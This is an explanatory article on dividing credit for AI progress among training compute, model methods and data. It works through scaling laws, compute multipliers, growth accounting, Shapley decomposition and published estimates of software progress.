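# How much algorithms, training data and iteration speed each contribute to AI progress

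## What has to be measured

AI progress is the growth in what AI systems can do. Most research into its causes concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Developers then train these models further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, named three drivers of AI progress: algorithmic innovation, data, and the computing power available for training. How much each contributes matters because computing power is expensive and a few companies hold much of it, while ideas and datasets can spread. The speed at which research teams test ideas should be treated separately rather than as a fourth driver, for reasons explained later.

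### Compute, loss and scores

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform over a whole training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, follows the usual practice of counting it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure leaves out the computing that a finished model uses each time it answers a question. For the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb:

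$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train.

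Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For language models, the loss is a penalty for bad predictions, averaged over many tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth.

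Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that the model has a suitable size and enough text to read:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens. This is a scaling law. Its exponent is very small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form that treats model size and data separately and adds a floor:

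$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and as it trains on more text, respectively. These laws are fitted to experimental results, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

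Developers measure how well models do the tasks users care about with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with a marking scheme. Because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple. They rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, then fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute $C$ with $-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$. Curves fitted on smaller runs predicted accuracy on runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two percentage points over twelve benchmarks.

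But the runs in each fit shared one recipe, and the link is much looser across developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes wide differences in reasoning and instruction-following among models with similar training compute. Factors other than compute separate those models, and the rest of the subject is about measuring those factors.

### Software progress and its unit

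OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The difference is due to software progress, which means every improvement that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability.

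Software progress consists of progress in model methods and in data. Model methods are the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the training schedule, and the split of compute between model size and data. Data progress means training data that is larger, better filtered or otherwise improved. Developers can improve both late in a model's development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

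A gain from training on more tokens can count as a model method rather than data progress. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points above Gopher. This gain counts as a model method because it came from splitting a fixed compute budget differently between parameters and tokens. The compute needed to train on more tokens is already included in $C$, through $D$. Data progress concerns which text the model is trained on, and whether the developer has enough of it to avoid repeating the same pages many times.

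Improvements of such different kinds need a common unit. Ten points on a mathematics test is not the same amount of progress as ten points on a general-knowledge quiz, and neither converts into a fall in loss. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted improvements into training compute. They compared a model's scores with and without an improvement at the same amount of compute, $C$, then estimated how much compute, $C'$, the unimproved recipe would need to reach the higher score. They call the ratio $C'/C$ the compute-equivalent gain. A shorter name is the compute multiplier.

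Suppose an old recipe scores 60% on some test after $10^{24}$ FLOP of training, and a new recipe scores 60% after a quarter of that. The new recipe has a multiplier of 4. The developer can use less compute for the same score, or use the full $10^{24}$ FLOP and get the score that the old recipe would have reached with $4 \times 10^{24}$. That last figure is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute times the multiplier. A model trained with the new recipe and five times as much compute would have twenty times the effective compute of the original. Hernandez and Brown used the same multiplication to estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 from compute and 25 from algorithms. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, a multiplier of 4 at a fixed compute budget lowers the loss by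 less than 7%, so the raw loss is a poor guide to what the improvement is worth in money and chips.

A multiplier applies only to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows users' instructions, improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would. The same training brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Some techniques also increase the compute needed to produce each answer, which is not counted in training compute. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 candidate answers had a multiplier above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

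The multiplier may also depend on how much compute the developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function, $f(C)$: the new recipe with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old recipe with compute $C$. Suppose that loss above the floor falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old recipe and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

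$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

When the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has a steeper curve, the multiplier grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

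*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the direction of comparison also matters. The extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model equals the compute that 2024 methods save when reproducing a 2020 model if the multiplier is constant. When the multiplier depends on scale, the two can differ greatly, and a claim such as "methods improved tenfold" is meaningless without a stated scale.

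Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, makes it unclear what to count as training compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training gives a compute multiplier above 30, but that leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not by itself take a developer beyond the capabilities its largest model has already reached.

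### The residual

Economists met the same problem of credit in the 1950s, when they tried to explain why national output had grown. Growth accounting, the procedure they settled on, divides the growth of output among the measured inputs and assigns what is left over to better technique. In its standard form,

$$g_{\text{output}} = s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + \text{residual}$$

where $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labour and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to each. The leftover bears the name of Robert Solow, who published the method in 1957.

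The residual was large. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Output had grown about thirteenfold, while hours worked had tripled and capital had grown tenfold. Combined, with three times as much weight on labour as on capital, inputs had grown 3.8-fold. That left a factor of about 3.5 that neither labour nor capital explained, which Abramovitz attributed to a "complex of little understood forces". Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers found the size of the residual embarrassing and then attributed it to technical change and other gains in efficiency. That label implied that they had found the cause, when they had only subtracted the growth in inputs from the growth in output. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* quotes Solow's own statement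 that "technical change" was shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", the rule that turns inputs into output. Abramovitz later wrote in *Search for the Sources of Growth* that the residual was clearly not a measure of advancing knowledge alone.

"Algorithmic progress" has had much the same career. Hernandez and Brown describe earlier work on chess and Go programs by Katja Grace, who estimated how much playing strength each doubling of hardware bought and credited all the remaining improvement to software. Later methods are more refined but keep the subtraction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into one capability scale and models each system's place on it as

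$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b$$

It estimates the slope $k$ from families of models that share a recipe, then sets $b$ for every model to whatever compute does not explain. It measures "algorithmic progress" by the rise in $b$ over time, although its recipes include data as well as algorithms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also lists the failure to separate better algorithms from better data as a weakness of compute efficiency measures in general.

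The residual also includes errors. If an analyst underestimates a model's training compute, or if its developer trained it to do well on a particular benchmark, the error is counted as better software. Ho thinks most of the residual may come from data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer, and therefore prefers "software progress". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page notes that people often use "algorithmic progress" for gains from data quality and training techniques too.

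Solow's model also treated the growth of technology as determined outside the model, and some AI estimates do the same. One of Ho's earlier models assumes that software quality rises over time and is the same for every laboratory on a given date, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false". Such models leave out the people and experiments that produce the improvements, so they can't account for how fast those people work or how fast the experiments run.

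### Inputs to a model and inputs to research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses two production functions. The first relates a model's capabilities to training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. The second relates improvements in algorithmic efficiency to research labour, experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas) and help from existing AI systems. The output of the second function is a flow, an amount of improvement per month, which accumulates into the stock of methods that the model draws on.

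Iteration speed is how quickly a team can choose an idea, code it, test it and learn from the result. It affects how fast the team finds improvements to methods and data. For example, two teams might start from the same recipe and find improvements that each reduce the compute required by a factor of 1.2. A team that finds one a month would reduce it by a factor of about 9 in a year, while a team working twice as fast would find 24 and reduce it by a factor of about 79. The real gap would be smaller, because improvements overlap and good ideas get scarcer. The 24 changes to methods and data account for the faster team's entire reduction, so an analyst who credited methods and data and then added a share for iteration speed would count the same gain twice.

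So iteration speed cannot be a fourth share of progress. It helps explain why methods and data have contributed as much as they have by a given date, which is a separate question from how to divide the credit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary differently in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, counting better research processes as "software advances" alongside data, algorithms and code. That suits a paper about whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration. For dividing credit, however, it mixes a cause with its effects, since a better process changes a model only through the methods and data it leads to.

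Compute, unlike iteration speed, contributes both to training the final model and to the research behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, with the rest going to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. A laboratory with many chips can therefore train a bigger model and also test more ideas, but a decomposition of the finished model counts the gains from those tests under methods. This makes a large share for methods weaker evidence that compute matters little. Besides chips and staff, the length of training runs limits how quickly a team can learn from its largest experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more.

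Arguments about AI progress often shift between three questions: what explains past gains, who can compete without much compute, and what limits the next gains. Answering the first means accounting for the inputs to models. On the second, a developer with a tenth of a rival's training compute needs ten times the rival's multiplier to match its effective compute. Whether that is feasible depends on how well good methods and data work at small scale, and on how easily others can copy them. For the third, the research function matters as much as the model, and past shares are a poor guide. An input that drove most of the growth so far may now be plentiful, while another that accounted for little of it may have become the binding constraint, the one whose increase would speed progress most for its cost.

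## Choosing an accounting model

Dividing the credit requires a formula that links a model's inputs to its effective compute. The simplest one multiplies training compute $C$ by a multiplier $m$ for the model methods and a multiplier $q$ for the data:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times m \times q$$

Many analyses merge $m$ and $q$ into a single software multiplier. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should instead treat compute, algorithms and data as three terms.

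Products are awkward to share out. If compute grows fivefold and software threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and neither five nor three is a part of fifteen in the way that a slice is part of a cake. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Writing $G$ for the factor by which each quantity grows over some period,

$$\ln G_{\text{eff}} = \ln G_C + \ln G_m + \ln G_q$$

and the share of compute is

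$$s_C = \frac{\ln G_C}{\ln G_C + \ln G_m + \ln G_q}$$

with the matching formula for methods and data. A share is the fraction of the doublings that an input supplied. If effective compute grows 32-fold, it doubles five times. If training compute grew eightfold over the same period, it supplied three of those doublings, or 60%. Solow's growth accounting needed a weight for each input, but this formula doesn't, because the multipliers are already in units of compute. One percent more of any factor means one percent more effective compute.

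Comparing the raw multipliers instead gives very different answers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that from 2014 to 2023 better software was worth about 22,000 times more compute, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Software's share of the total is 2% using the raw multipliers and 42% using the log formula. Similarly, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts data gains at 3.24 times model gains by dividing a 12.0-fold multiplier by a 3.7-fold one. In logarithms, data contributed 1.9 times as much as model methods, or about two thirds of the software progress in that experiment.

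### How much of the growth is compute

Training compute is the easiest of the three inputs to track. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports slightly slower growth of about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a wider set of "notable" models, such as those that set a new state of the art or had many users. The highest training compute estimate in that database is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

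Compute estimates for single models are much less reliable than the trend across models. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. For the rest, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes 90% intervals that range from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative estimates. Random errors partly cancel in a trend across many models, but not in a comparison of two. Epoch AI also infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores. Using those estimates to explain the same scores is circular, and an analyst who does so will find little software progress because the estimates rest on the assumption that there was none.

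Now suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold. The share of compute is $\ln 5 / \ln 15$, or 59%. With software at tenfold a year, the share drops to 41%. Anson Ho's best guess, in an essay for Epoch AI, is tenfold with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and that range covers almost every position anyone might want to defend:

| Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share of compute | Share of software |
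|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% | 71% |

Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less than uncertainty about software progress. With software progress fixed at threefold, raising compute growth from fourfold to sixfold increases compute's share from 56% to 62%. Compute's share of AI progress therefore depends mostly on the rate of software progress, the least certain number in the calculation, and any claim that compute or software clearly dominates rests on an assumption about that rate.

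### Software inside a scaling law

The product $C \times m \times q$ treats compute as one lump. But a model can fall short because it has too few parameters or because it has read too little text, and an improvement that helps with one shortage may do little for the other. Ho and colleagues therefore put software progress inside the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They replaced parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year $Y$:

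$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates of improvement, and $Y_0$ is a reference year. Training compute is about $6ND$, so software raises effective compute at the rate $a + b$. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months, since $1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8$.

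It is a mistake to read $a$ as progress in model methods and $b$ as progress in data, because effective data can rise either when a developer cleans the text or when a better optimizer lets a model learn more from the same text. Ho and colleagues warn that they cannot separate these causes with their model. Their equation also assumes a steady exponential trend that does not change the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but versions in which the exponents change over time fitted the historical data about as well. They had too little data to determine whether software progress shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper, although the two possibilities have very different consequences for anyone with a small compute budget.

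### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually correct for this in benchmark scores by converting them to log-odds, or logits. A score $y$ between 0 and 1 becomes $\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right)$, which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. This straightens the S-shaped curve, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds at any score.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this form on 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with scores adjusted for guessing. In simplified form, their equation is

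$$\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a software effect, such as the advantage of models from a later period. The compute multiplier that corresponds to $\delta$ is

$$M = 10^{\,\delta/\beta_c}$$

Using ten times as much compute adds an estimated 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first third with the same compute and type of developer, so the compute multiplier is $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5.

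Small errors in the slope $\beta_c$ become large errors in the multiplier because $\beta_c$ is in the denominator of an exponent. Moving the slope by one standard error in either direction, with $\delta$ held fixed, gives a multiplier between about 5 and about 14. A shallow slope makes software look powerful because it would take a lot of compute to achieve the same gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead modelled the accuracy of image classifiers as the product of two S-shaped terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data. If the data term is 0.7, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 70%. This is more realistic than a plain product of multipliers, but the effect of more compute then depends on how much data there is, and we can no longer use the log formula to divide the credit.

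### Shapley decomposition

Suppose a developer scores 20 on a test with an old model design and old data. Better data alone would raise the score to 30, and a better design alone to 25. With both, the score would be 40. How much of the 20-point gain is due to data?

If the developer introduces the data first, data adds 10 points and the design then adds another 10. If the design comes first, it adds 5 points and data adds 15. Nothing about the finished model favours one order over the other. A Shapley decomposition, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over them:

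$$\text{data} = \frac{10 + 15}{2} = 12.5, \qquad \text{design} = \frac{10 + 5}{2} = 7.5$$

The credits given to each cause always add up to the whole gain. Three causes can be added in six orders, and Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six to divide gains among algorithms, compute and the number of training images.

The separate gains in the example, 10 and 5 points, add up to only 15. The other 5 points appear only when the developer has both improvements, and the Shapley method splits them equally by convention. This is a reasonable way to share out credit afterwards, but no developer would gain the 12.5 points it credits to the data. A developer deciding whether to buy the data should expect 10 points with the old design or 15 with the better one.

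When causes do not interact, each contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added, so averaging over orders is unnecessary. In the multiplicative model, a threefold software gain adds $\ln 3$ to the logarithm of effective compute at any amount of compute. A Shapley decomposition of that logarithm therefore gives the same shares as the table above. Shapley decomposition is worth using for losses, scores and other outcomes where the size of one gain depends on the others.

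### Choices that change the shares

Even with an agreed formula, an analyst must choose whether to divide up the level of performance or its growth. Mertens and colleagues did both, using the top-scoring model in each period. Compute accounted for 77% of the level for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. Growth between the two models was 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9 (about 116% of the growth), shared software progress +0.7, and the developer's own technique +0.3. A residual specific to the two models contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models would suggest. Growth is the better choice because the change between two models does not depend on where the analyst puts zero (here, small developers in the first period), as shares of a level do.

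The +2.9 also depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Mertens and colleagues put it at $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, about four times the highest figure for any model in Epoch AI's database as of late 2026. They relied on outside estimates because OpenAI has not supplied the inputs for that calculation. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would drop to about +2.1 at the same slope and the leftover would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but its contribution would no longer exceed the total gain. Compute was also the largest contributor when they repeated the analysis without models that relied on those estimates.

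The result reverses if we follow the smallest adequate model instead of the best one. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, and its training compute fell about 50-fold. In log-odds, compute contributed −1.4, shared progress +0.7, and developers' own techniques +0.8. The same regression on the same dataset therefore supports both "frontier progress is mostly compute" and "small models improved entirely through software". These claims answer different questions, and people who argue about whether scale matters often have different questions in mind.

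The estimated rate of software progress also depends on how hard the performance target is. In image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.7 months. Older designs might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, if they could reach it at all, which makes newer software look almost infinitely better. With an easy target, the improvement looks smaller because older designs can reach it with a little more compute.

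Each factor's share of progress also changes with the period. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, to the later ResNeXt-101, but with 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and larger system. Ho and colleagues found a similar drop in language models. Better use of parameters and data accounted for 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later.

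Software's share of progress can fall even if software progress has not slowed. If software improves threefold every year while annual compute growth speeds up from twofold to fivefold, software's share falls from 61% to 41%. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation for their own result because they saw no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer arrived.

The estimated shares can also depend on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues' growth factors imply a compute share of 58% in log terms, while their Shapley decomposition of pairs of models gives 60% to 95%. The pairs cover different periods, but the decomposition also divides up the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. On that scale, a fall from 100 to 50 counts ten times as much as a fall from 10 to 5, while in logarithms the two are equal. The choice of scale does not always matter much.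 When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their decomposition in log-odds, the algorithm shares changed by less than two percentage points, far less than they varied between pairs of models.

Loss has a drawback when training data is one of the causes being studied, because a model's loss on any text partly reflects how closely that text resembles its training data. Benchmarks avoid that problem but add the biases of whoever chose the questions. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared software progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times more on a set of hard mathematics problems.

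### When compute and software are not separate

These calculations get harder when improvements depend on scale. Suppose the methods multiplier follows $m = kC^{0.2}$. If a developer uses five times more compute with the same methods, $m$ rises by a factor of $5^{0.2}$, or 1.38. The log formula then assigns one sixth of the growth in effective compute to methods, even though the methods have not changed.

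Giving compute all the credit for the 1.38 instead is not obviously fairer, because the extra compute would have achieved less without the invention. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. In a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same recipe, each new model has a bigger compute multiplier than the last when compared with an LSTM, but the multiplier stays at 1 when the baseline is an earlier transformer. A share for methods therefore needs a stated baseline as well as a stated amount of compute. Improvements to methods can also overlap, in which case multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect.

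Some methods matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* makes this point to caution against a naive reading of its own result. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to be practical. Much research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles. A technique that allows a stable run with 100 times more compute may have a multiplier close to 1 in a small experiment, and its benefit is then attributed to compute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer's measured gain may likewise understate its importance if it also made large-scale training worthwhile. Changing the formula doesn't fix this, because the technique's contribution depends on how large models would have become without it, and historical data don't include those models.

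The multiplicative model is still the best default for progress at the frontier, because anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and see how the result changes. Shapley decomposition is better suited to a controlled experiment that measures every combination of causes. In the historical studies, most of those combinations never existed, so researchers have to estimate their scores with a fitted equation.

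### Past shares and the next dollar

An input's share of past growth depends on how much the input grew as well as how useful it was. Compute's share is large partly because developers kept sharply increasing their spending on it. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 49% a year. Together these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute, and bigger budgets account for most of it. If developers had spent the money on data instead, data's share would probably have been larger, whether or not that would have been a better use of the money.

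The next dollar should go where it buys the most additional effective compute. For a developer about to spend $100 million on a training run, 10% more effective compute costs about $10 million in extra computing. If a data-cleaning project would achieve the same gain for $3 million, it is the better buy, even if data accounted for only a tenth of past progress. After the easy cleaning is done, the next 10% might cost $30 million, and extra computing would be cheaper even if data had accounted for most past progress. A data improvement that saves 10% is worth about $10 million on this run and $100 million on one ten times larger, so heavy spending on compute can make it more worthwhile to invest in software.

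Past sources of growth can also run out. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. Gains from selecting better data are limited too, and most of the datasets tested in *pretraining progress is mostly data* were different selections from the same web crawl. How much a shortage of one input slows progress depends on how easily the others can replace it. The multiplicative model can't be used to estimate this, because it assumes that doubling compute always makes up for halving either multiplier.

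## Estimating software progress from records of past models

Most estimates of the rate of software progress come from records of released models. For each model, an analyst needs the release date, the training compute and some measure of performance. The analyst can then estimate a yearly rate by tracking how the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time, or by fitting an equation that relates performance to compute and date across all the models. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

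### The least compute for a fixed score

To follow the least compute, an analyst picks a score and goes through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, these record-setters form a falling line, and its slope gives the rate of software progress. With only two models, where the later one came out $m$ months after the earlier one and took $r$ times less compute, the calculation is

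$$\text{annual rate} = r^{12/m}$$

A fourfold saving over two years is therefore a rate of 2× a year.

Hernandez and Brown applied this approach to image classifiers by re-implementing popular open-source models and measuring how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. Over about seven years, the compute required fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. They also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 network at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, an improvement of about 3.9× a year. Even careful measurements of the rate therefore depend on the benchmark and threshold chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that this choice can change the result about tenfold.

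### Fitting an equation to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to many image classifiers at once, which avoided the need to choose a single target. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed about 45% of the gains to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets, though the split varied widely between pairs of models.

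Ho and colleagues took the same approach to language. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and 231 of those models had all the information they needed. With the steady growth in effective parameters and effective data written out, their version of the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

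Here $t$ is the release date, in years after the reference year. The coefficients $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ describe how much the loss falls with each passing year when $N$ and $D$ stay the same. Dividing the yearly coefficients by the exponents converts a year of progress into an equivalent amount of scaling:

$$g = \frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{halving time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

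They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version sets $E$ to zero, because they could not estimate it reliably from the data, and explains about 91% of the variation in loss among the models left out. In it, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a 2024 study.

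The real uncertainty is larger, because that interval leaves out uncertainty about the form of the equation. Pooling the ten versions of the equation that predicted best gives a halving time of 7.8 months, but with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which means progress of between 1.6× and 256× a year. Anson Ho, the first author, has since recalculated with updated data and now gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

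The same fit produced the Shapley split of 60–95% for compute and 5–40% for algorithms. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, 49% of the improvement came from a larger model, 32% from more text, 17% from better use of text and 2% from better use of parameters. The total of the last two figures was more stable than the split between them. According to Anson Ho, small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse which of the two is larger, so the split is weak evidence that data drove software progress.

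The study also attributed a 7.2-fold compute multiplier to the transformer (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain calls for more caution because it comes from extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

### Estimates with newer models

Those records stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends the record with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The slope $k$ on its capability scale, the gain from more compute with the same software, averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Software raised the capability of frontier models by 0.297 units a year, so the annual rate was

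$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate the slope. The estimate is 4× a year with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals for the three generations run from 1× to 50×. In the central estimate, software accounts for about 0.30 of the 0.55 units that frontier models gained each year, or just over half. That is a much larger share than in the earlier study, which covered an older period, left out later training and measured prediction of text instead of performance on tasks.

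Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different yardstick. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon grows at a logarithmic rate $g_H$ and training compute at $g_C$, software progress is

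$$g_A = \frac{g_H}{\varepsilon} - g_C$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more compute with the same software. Their estimate is 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

Again, the estimate depends mostly on the slope, $\varepsilon$. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows fivefold a year, a slope of 0.45, close to their own, gives software progress of 2.8× a year. A slope of 0.35 gives 6×, and 0.60 gives 1.4×. They estimated the slope from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred the time horizon for most of those models from other benchmarks.

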